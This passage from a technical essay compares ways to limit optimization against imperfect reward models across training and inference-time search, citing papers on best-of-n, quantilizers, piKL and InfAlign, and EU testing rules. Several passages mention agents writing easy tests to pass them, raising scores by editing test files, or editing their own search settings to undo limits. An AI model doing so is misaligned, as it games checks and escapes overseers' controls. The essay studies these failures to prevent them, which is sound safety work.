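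Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the sampled policy than that exact solution does. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and β = σ/2, the divergence of soft best-of-n stays below 2 nats for any number of draws. Plain best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20.

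They also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate without knowing the exact solution. For each pool of n answers, let wᵢ be the probability of returning answer i, and calculate

sum over i of wᵢ × log(n wᵢ)

For a pool of four with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this quantity is 0.45 nats. Its average over many pools is at least the true divergence, and exceeds the exact solution's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search by Phan and colleagues suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

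For rare harms, the density ratio matters more. If scores span a range of R, no answer's weight is more than exp(R/β) times another's, so the largest density ratio relative to the sampled policy is at most

n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−R/β))

With R = 3β, this is 15.5 for 64 draws and never exceeds e³, or about 20. Aminian and colleagues earlier bounded the KL divergence by the logarithm of the same expression. When R is much larger than β, the expression is close to n, and soft selection offers little extra protection against rare harms.

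HedgeTune can also choose β. Khalaf and colleagues apply soft best-of-n to the positions u instead of the raw scores. They then simulate many pools and look for the β at which the within-pool covariance between true value and position, weighted by the selection probabilities, averages zero. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, and they report that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

Their alternative, Best-of-Poisson, has only one setting. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. The returned position is below u with probability u × exp(−μ(1 − u)), so its density is

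(1 + μu) × exp(−μ(1 − u))

The largest density ratio is 1 + μ, the average number of draws. If positions serve as the scores, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average position. A developer can therefore use it to imitate penalized training with little compute before doing any such training, but still needs true-value data to choose μ.

### Making extra draws harmless

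In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues, whose coverage measure is the average density ratio introduced earlier, show why this is a drawback. They consider a method that can draw answers from the sampled policy and has access to their probabilities and proxy scores, but never their true values. The reward model's mean squared error on the sampled policy's answers is ε². They compare the method's average true value with that of some better policy whose average density ratio relative to the sampled policy is C.

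No method can guarantee to match the better policy. For any method and any feasible C of at least 16, there is a case in which it falls short by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 16 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.1. More computation can't remove it, because the scores don't indicate which answers are scored wrongly. The bound is for the worst case, so a particular system may do better.

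Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because more draws also find rarer errors. If answers with total probability p are overrated by e, they add p × e² to the mean squared error. When p = 1/n, e can therefore be as large as √(n × ε²) and still be consistent with the measured ε². A search with n draws includes at least one of these answers about 63% of the time, so best-of-n will usually return one if they score highest.

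With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n ≈ 137, where each is about 0.12. The corresponding term in the best possible guarantee is √(C × ε²) = 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n closes this gap.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets the strength of selection separately from the number of draws. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π_s(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

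where π_s is the sampled policy and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution when the penalty is on the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. An answer's density ratio then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.2, the largest possible ratio is 6 with the chi-squared penalty and e⁵, or 148, with the KL penalty.

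Suppose the method draws four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. An answer with score r gets the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), and the method sets the cutoff λ to 1/3 so that the four weights average 1. It then uses rejection sampling, going through the answers one at a time and accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The acceptance probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The method returns the first answer it accepts, or one more ordinary draw if it accepts none.

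Once the method has enough draws to accept an answer almost every time, further draws mostly go unused. The average proxy score stops rising, and the guarantee holds for any larger number of draws. With the best choice of β, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best that any method can achieve. Choosing that β requires estimates of C and ε², or a test on answers with known true values.

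Huang and colleagues also ran InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems on which best-of-n's accuracy had risen and then fallen. With the same reward model, OASST, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising or leveled off. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer from the model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
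|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The uncertainties are about 1 point, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no search. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses its best β but doesn't tune n for best-of-n. In the experiment that varied the number of draws, the system returned the best-of-n answer when rejection sampling accepted nothing. A developer who wants the theoretical guarantee would need to return an ordinary draw instead.

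### Adapting to the prompt or the answer

A single β is a compromise between prompts on which the proxy score is reliable and prompts on which it is not. Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the selection rule to each prompt, based on how many of its answers score close to the maximum. It scales scores to a maximum of 1 and looks at the top K of n answers, where K is about √n. If g is the gap between the maximum and the score ranked K + 1, and gᵢ is the gap for the answer ranked i, the estimate is

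κ = average, over the top K answers, of log(g/gᵢ)

A large κ means that many answers lie close to the maximum. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts, and gives each answer a weight of

(1 + (α − 1) × r/β)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/β), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight grows linearly with r, much as in InferenceTimePessimism. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked under the exponential rule as one that scores 0.5, and 1.8 times as likely under the linear rule. At the median prompt, where α = 1.5, the ratio is 2.9, so the method is usually much closer to the linear rule.

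On the math and multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier, and on a preference task, Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true value than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and that their formula for α is a rule of thumb. The estimate also uses only proxy scores, so two prompts with identical scores get the same treatment even if the high scores are right for one and wrong for the other.

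The caution score works on individual answers. Yu and colleagues, whose penalty on unusual features appeared earlier among the alternatives to ensembles, adapted it from a method that rewards learning agents for exploring unfamiliar situations. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the sampled policy. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so the search uses

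adjusted score = proxy score − λ × (squared distance between predicted and actual features)

Training the predictor requires prompts but no human judgments. Yu and colleagues trained it on grade-school math and tested it on three sets of problems, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 answers.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
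|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This shows how misleading the reward model was and suggests that some of the benefit may come from avoiding badly formatted answers. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer that lacked the required format from first to 996th place out of 1,000.

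The predictor must also not be too good. Larger predictors reproduced the features more closely but led to lower accuracy with 512 answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Features from an untrained random network helped much less, with a best accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same test. The method does not protect against harmful answers that look ordinary.

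### The case for well-tuned best-of-n

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about best-of-n. Block also co-wrote the paper that introduced InferenceTimePessimism. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned answer has a higher true value than a random answer from the sampled policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by e, the share of random answer pairs that it ranks in the wrong order.

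Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so selection can raise the rate of ranking errors, e, at most n-fold. These errors contribute about n × e to the shortfall in win rate. A second term covers good answers that the search fails to find, and it shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove that with the right n, best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee that any method can give. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism does much worse on win rate, whatever the value of β.

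The two theories disagree because one measures errors by their effect on the win rate and the other by their effect on the average true value. Suppose a search returns excellent answers 99% of the time and disastrous ones 1% of the time. The disasters lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, but they can lower the average true value by any amount, depending on how bad they are. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers that greatly change the average but hardly change the win rate.

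Sriraman and Block have good reasons for their choice. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n picks. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons, which may not define a numerical true value. So win rate is a natural target for a chatbot that competes on user preference. But it is the wrong target for a developer worried about rare, serious harm, because it gives a disaster the same weight as a narrow loss.

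Experiments on math problems can't settle the disagreement. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average true value are equivalent, and both theories predict that well-tuned best-of-n performs well. Under both theories, too large an n does harm. If the reward model ranks 10% of pairs in the wrong order, n × e reaches 1 at 10 draws, and the win-rate guarantee doesn't cover larger n.

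Sriraman and Block suggest making larger searches safe by choosing at random from the top 1/M of the n answers. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M and the sampled policy as the trusted distribution. With M = 16, the system picks from the top 4 of 64 draws or the top 64 of 1,024. Either way, no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the sampled policy. The ranking errors then contribute about M × e, which doesn't grow with the number of draws.

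In the earlier example with a peak at n ≈ 12.5, choosing at random from the top eighth of a large pool gives an average true value of 0.80. Best-of-n reaches at most 0.68, with a larger density ratio. Random choice does better here because it often avoids the overrated answers at the very top. If the proxy score were accurate, random choice would do worse than best-of-n with the same number of draws. The developer still has to choose M, and can do so with the same true-value tests used to choose n.

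### Which policy the guarantees start from

All of these methods measure departures from the sampled policy, and the guarantees that involve reward-model error use the error on that policy's answers. Huang and colleagues state that the sampled policy may already have been trained with reinforcement learning. Their theorems still hold in that case, but ε² must then be the reward model's error on the trained policy's answers. As with pessimism margins, an error measured on the reference policy's answers can be far too low after training.

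If the trained policy's largest density ratio relative to the reference policy is M, the reward model's mean squared error can be up to M times as high on the trained policy's answers as on the reference policy's. For example, if the trained policy perfectly imitates best-of-16 and the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error on the trained policy's answers can be as high as 0.4. The earlier bound on the average error after best-of-64 then rises from 0.57 to 2.3, which is larger than the whole scale and therefore uninformative. The actual increase in error may be much smaller, and the developer can estimate it by collecting true values for a few hundred of the trained policy's answers and comparing them with the proxy scores.

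HedgeTune's calibration is also valid only for the policy that produced the labeled answers, so the developer has to repeat it after each round of training. If training has already brought the policy to its peak true value, the best n may be 1. HedgeTune can then prevent further harm from search, but it can't undo overoptimization from training.

The caution score has a similar weakness. If its predictor learns from the trained policy's answers, an exploit that training has made common looks familiar and gets little or no penalty. Training the predictor on the reference policy's answers instead would make such an exploit stand out more, but would also penalize genuine improvements that the reference policy rarely produces.

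Even with a correct error estimate, limits on the search don't bound the total distance from the reference policy. Suppose the chatbot from the opening example has normally distributed scores with σ/β = 4 after training, and the developer adds soft best-of-n with β = σ/2 and many draws. The bound by Phan and colleagues limits the search to 2 nats from the trained policy. But when training and search use the same score, their values of 1/β add, so σ/β is 4 + 2 = 6 for the whole system, and the final answers are close to 18 nats from the reference policy.

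Choosing at random from the top sixteenth has the same problem, because its density ratios multiply those from training. If the trained policy imitates best-of-8,100, the largest ratio relative to the reference policy can be about 130,000 instead of 16.

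## Deciding where the limit belongs

A developer can limit only the trained policy, train for a search known in advance, penalize the search for deviating from a trusted policy, or set one limit for the whole system and divide it between training and search. The right choice depends mostly on how well the developer knows and controls the search that will run at deployment.

### Limiting only the trained policy

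The simplest choice is to keep the training penalty and add no limit to the search. The training software already computes the penalty, and the team that trains the model doesn't have to coordinate with the team that builds a product on it.

If the search is fixed, the developer can tune β for the whole system, even though the penalty still acts on the trained policy. The developer trains several versions with different values of β, runs each inside the real search, and keeps the one whose final answers have the highest true value. The result holds only for that search, and a β tuned with best-of-4 may be far too small for best-of-64.

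It may also work if the search is weak, but whether a search is weak depends on how its strength is measured. Adding best-of-4 to the chatbot from the opening example makes any given harm at most four times as likely. But if the chatbot's scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises its KL divergence from 8 to 12.8 nats, mostly through the extra term described in "Combining training and search". A developer who worries about rare harms might accept this search, but one who promised to stay within 8 nats would exceed that limit by 60%.

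### Training for a known search

If the developer knows which search will run, training can take it into account. InfAlign, the framework by Balashankar and colleagues, maximizes

(win rate after search) − β × KL(trained policy‖reference policy)

The win rate is the chance that the same search procedure returns a higher-scoring answer from the trained policy than from the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues prove that every search procedure has a modified reward for which ordinary KL-penalized training solves this problem. When the necessary derivatives exist, an answer's modified reward is the rate at which the win rate rises as the policy gives that answer more probability.

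For best-of-n, let F(v) be the chance that one answer from the trained policy ranks below position v in the reference policy's ranking. Best-of-n returns an answer below v with probability F(v)ⁿ from the trained policy and vⁿ from the reference policy. The win rate is therefore

1 − ∫₀¹ F(v)ⁿ × n vⁿ⁻¹ dv

Adding a little probability at position u raises F(v) for every v above u, so the modified reward is

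R(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ vⁿ⁻¹ dv

At the start of training, F(v) = v, and for n = 4 the modified reward equals −(16/7) × (1 − u⁷). Moving an answer from the bottom of the ranking to the median gains less than 1% of the reward's range, because the search will discard weak answers. Moving it from the bottom to the 90th percentile gains 48%. Without search (n = 1), the modified reward is u − 1.

The exact reward depends on F, which changes as the policy trains, and updating both repeatedly is impractical for a real language model. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use an approximation with three steps:

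1. Calibrate the score. For each training question, draw 100 answers from the reference policy and replace every score with the share of those answers that it beats.
2. Transform the result with a fixed function that suits the search. For best-of-4, e^(10u) did almost as well in simulations as the exact solution.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the transformed score.

With 100 draws, the calibration is coarse: it guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimated positions are within 0.14 of the true ones, and it gives the top position to every answer that beats all 100. A search over 64 answers selects mostly among the top few percent, where the calibration distinguishes answers least well.

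In tests with Google's PaLM-2 models, the method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarization over the best alternative training method. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The functions tuned for 2 and 4 draws also beat the alternatives at 32 draws, so a moderate mistake about n may not matter much.

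Bagirov and colleagues, whose coding experiments showed the loss of diversity described earlier, proposed a similar remedy. They reward each program according to the best scores in groups of k programs that include it. This raised the average best-of-k score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. The objective as written in their paper penalizes KL divergence from the previous version of the policy, so it limits the size of each update but not how far the policy moves over the whole of training.

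InfAlign doesn't limit the final outputs either, because search affects the first term of its objective but not the penalty. A trained policy that imitates best-of-4 is 0.64 nats from the reference policy, and its penalty is the same whether the product later draws 4 answers or 64. But the final outputs are 1.8 nats from the reference policy with 4 answers and 4.5 nats with 64.

Moving the penalty to the searched outputs can force training to make the model worse. In the extreme case, the final outputs must match the reference policy exactly. Let F(u) be the share of the trained policy's answers that rank in the bottom fraction u of the reference policy's answers. If the product uses best-of-4, F(u)⁴ must equal u, so half of the trained policy's answers must come from the bottom sixteenth of the ranking. The search would compensate for this, but anyone who sampled the model without the search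 would get the bad answers. If the search alone exceeds the limit, it is better to weaken the search.

### Penalizing the search for leaving a trusted policy

Research on games offers the best-developed example of a limit inside the search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents piKL, a method for building programs that play well but still like people. piKL penalizes the search for departing from an "anchor policy" trained to imitate human games.

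They applied it to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, in a version without messages between players. On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely moves for each player. It then simulates many rounds in which all the players choose moves and adjust to one another. After many rounds, the probability of move a approaches

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

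Here τ is the anchor policy, Q(a) is the move's average estimated value, and λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the exact solution for penalized training, with λ in place of β.

Jacob and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. A Diplomacy score lies between 0 and 1, so λ = 0.1 guarantees at most 10 nats per turn. At λ = 0.001, the bound is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

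With λ = 0.1, the program matched the imitation policy closely in predicting human moves and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. The mild penalty improved play, probably because the other players in these games were imitations of people. Against more varied opponents, the advantage over unpenalized search was smaller (32.9% against 31.3%) and could be noise.

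Jacob and colleagues combined a chess model that imitates players rated around 1900 with Monte Carlo tree search, which has a built-in penalty of this kind. Search with a moderate penalty raised the model's accuracy in predicting such players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, but search with the weakest penalty tested lowered it to 52.4%.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same fixed human anchor in both training and search. Two versions of its agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA, an agent trained and run without the anchor, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors for the agents were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament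 doesn't show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people.

In the more relevant comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues gave several agents identical search settings and varied only their training. The agents trained without the anchor drifted from human play and scored far worse against human-like opponents. A penalty in the search doesn't correct the value estimates and candidate moves that the search inherits from unrestricted training.

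These results are weaker evidence for strict limits than they may appear. Diplodocus allows for the possibility that other players stay close to human play, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a one-percentage-point advantage in estimated score multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the anchor hardly restrains the final choice except among moves with nearly equal values. In addition, the aim was to cooperate with people and predict them, and a human-like policy isn't necessarily safe.

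The idea does carry over to language models. A developer can draw answers from the trained policy and select one with probability proportional to exp(s/β), where

s = proxy score − β × log(trained policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

With enough draws, the output approaches the exact solution for a penalty of strength β measured from the reference policy, regardless of how training changed the policy. Suppose β is 0.05 and two answers score 0.9 and 0.8. If training made the first e⁶ times as likely and the second e² times as likely, their adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and the second is about seven times as likely to be picked as the first. The correction cancels what training contributed, but it can't recover answers that training made almost impossible. For long answers, the log ratios may vary so much that a few draws dominate the selection, so the method needs a very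 large number of draws.

### Dividing a whole-system limit

The fourth choice is to set a limit on how far the final outputs may depart from the reference policy, then divide that limit between training and search. This suits a developer who controls both. Training takes less compute if the system will answer many questions, because the developer optimizes only once. Search is easier to adjust or switch off.

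For KL-penalized training followed by soft best-of-n with the same score, the values of 1/β add. Suppose the whole system may be optimized as strongly as a single round of training with β = 0.05, and training uses β = 0.08. The search's share is then

1/0.05 − 1/0.08 = 20 − 12.5 = 7.5

so its β may be no less than 1/7.5, or 0.133. Aminian and colleagues analyze soft best-of-n with draws from the reference policy, in which case the search can use the full limit of β = 0.05. With draws from this trained policy, the same setting would bring the total to 12.5 + 20 = 32.5, equivalent to β = 0.031.

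If the reference policy's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the whole-system limit is 8 nats. Training uses 3.1 nats, the search moves the outputs 1.1 nats from the trained policy, and the extra term accounts for the other 3.8. A developer who subtracted 3.1 from 8 and gave the search the remaining 4.9 nats would reach a total of 15.8. If the product uses plain best-of-n instead, n = 8 just fits within the limit.

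A limit on the density ratio is easier to divide. Suppose the reference policy causes some harm once in a billion answers and the developer will tolerate once in 100,000. The final system may then make an answer at most 10,000 times as likely. If the trained policy is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, it uses up a factor of 100, so

n ≤ 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The search can draw up to 100 complete answers. With best-of-4 at every step, only three steps fit, because three steps need 4³ = 64 draws and four need 4⁴ = 256.

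Most trained policies aren't quantilizers, and their largest density ratio is unknown. The developer can instead start from the trained policy's measured rate of harm. If the policy gives three million single answers in testing and none are harmful, the rate is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. With a tolerance of one in 100,000, the search may use up to 10 draws. This limit applies only to the kinds of questions tested.

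The limit also has to be outside the model's control. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds new agents. A coding agent that can edit its own search settings could likewise undo the division.

### When to recalculate

Both divisions depend on details that product teams often change. The table shows how the totals in the two examples shift if the developer changes such a detail without adjusting anything else. The first example uses soft best-of-n with many draws, and the second uses 100 draws.

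| Change | KL divergence (limit: 8 nats) | Largest density ratio (limit: 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many samples | about 8 nats | 40,000 |
| New search score, same ranking but twice the spread | 15 nats | 10,000 |
| Higher reasoning effort | unknown until measured | unknown until measured |
| Reset reference and a second identical round of training | 21 nats | 1 million |

Drawing more samples breaks the density-ratio limit but not the KL limit, while using a new scorer breaks only the KL limit. Higher effort changes the trained policy, so neither formula applies until the developer retests the system. In the last row, the second round of training exceeds the KL limit even before any search.

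### The cost of a limit

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind doubt that limits on optimization at deployment are worth the lost performance. They consider quantilizers and "satisficers", agents that take the first action above some threshold, and expect such designs to perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning uniformly.

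Limiting search can greatly reduce performance. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 gains about two thirds as much proxy score as best-of-10,000. The loss is much greater on very hard problems with a reliable checker. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of getting at least one solution is 1% with 100 draws and 63% with 10,000.

When the score is unreliable, however, much of the performance that a limit seems to give up is not real. Stronger optimization of an estimate made results worse in Diplomacy, in robot planners that did worse than their own policies, and in best-of-n on math problems, where accuracy fell. The objection about lost performance is therefore strongest against a single strict limit for every task. A developer could instead allow thousands of draws for proofs that a computer checks and only a few for advice that a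 reward model scores.

Shah and colleagues also note that researchers had not tested most of these designs in frontier systems, so their judgement is a forecast. The exception they mention is a narrower limit on training. If an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them, ordinary training can reward it for writing easy tests. With the limit, training gives the test-writing step no credit for later success and rewards it only if an overseer approves of the tests. In experiments, this prevented multi-step exploits.

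### Limits without a common unit

A whole-system limit assumes that the contributions of training and search can be combined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the limits on each method measure different things. Training can be limited by drift or the number of updates, selection by the number of candidates, and automatic prompt search by the number of rounds or the length of the text. A limit on edits to a prompt doesn't directly limit changes in behavior, since one added sentence can change every answer.

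The final outputs can still provide a common measure when the developer has access to the model's probabilities. For a changed prompt, the developer can draw answers with the new prompt and compare their probability under that prompt with their probability under the reference policy and the original prompt. This puts prompt changes, training and search on one scale of KL divergence. KL divergence is a poor guide to rare harms (see "Choosing what to measure"), so the developer still needs density ratios or measured failure rates for those. Some exploits can be blocked without measuring divergence at all. If an agent can raise its score by editing the test files, making those files read-only is more effective than any penalty.

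### Search that the provider can't see

Users can also search by asking again when they don't like an answer, and a company that builds on a model can generate many answers and choose among them with its own scorer. If the provider has already used the full limit of 10,000 and a user repeats the request 50 times and picks one result, the ratio can reach 500,000. A one-in-a-billion harm could then occur once in 2,000 such sessions.

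The provider can leave room for users' own searches. With q = 0.01 and 10 draws per answer, a user could make 10 requests before the total reached 10,000. Limits on repeated requests help keep users within that total, but people can open several accounts. If the provider publishes the model's weights, it can't limit users' searches and has to assume that some will be strong.

Training can also prepare a policy for hostile search. Balashankar and colleagues model an attacker who asks n times and uses the most harmful answer. At the start of training with n = 4, the modified reward for this case is proportional to −(1 − u)⁷, so nearly all of the incentive is to avoid the worst answers. The resulting policy had a win rate up to 5% higher than the best alternative when both faced this attack, but this improvement doesn't limit the rate of harm.

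### Better evaluators

Another objection is that developers should improve the scores instead of setting limits. The bound on reward-model error given earlier, √(C × ε²), partly supports this. Halving the typical error ε allows the average density ratio C to be four times as large for the same bound, so a developer who reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.05 could go from 64 draws to about 256.

This trade is less reliable for rare harms, because the evaluator's average error can fall without any improvement on the few answers that matter most. Density-ratio limits don't depend on the evaluator.

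*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that a sound rule for stopping a search needs evidence about quality that the search can't influence. If a developer improves the search by adding the best evaluator to it, that evaluator can no longer provide this evidence. The developer then needs another evaluator, or people, to decide where the limit should be.

### Rules on testing again

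The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses changes in deployment computation. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Those who sign agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the computing resources available when the model runs and the software around it. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which they may define by the amount of computation at deployment.

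Signatories to the code must write a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation at deployment, and changes in how other systems use the model. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete the full risk assessment before releasing it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly says that developers must carry out this process before releasing a model and before significant updates.

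The code doesn't define how large an increase is material, so the developer has to judge whether a move such as best-of-4 to best-of-64 qualifies. The AI Act also presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters wrote that they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A smaller company that adds a powerful search to someone else's model may therefore fall outside them.

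Testing also has to match the search in the product. The code requires evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives adjusting deployment computation as one example of how to do this. According to the institute, reported practices include using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, counting a success if any of five attempts works. Five attempts are too few if the product draws 64 answers, because the test then understates how often at least one of the 64 succeeds.

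The European code requires a developer's report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so the report is a natural place to record a whole-system limit. A developer could list the largest number of draws, the smallest β for the search, the scorer, the highest reasoning effort, and the original reference policy. If the product later went outside these limits or used a different scorer or reference policy, the developer would have grounds under the code to update the report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers that draws on the European code and a California law, also has a section on updating these reports.
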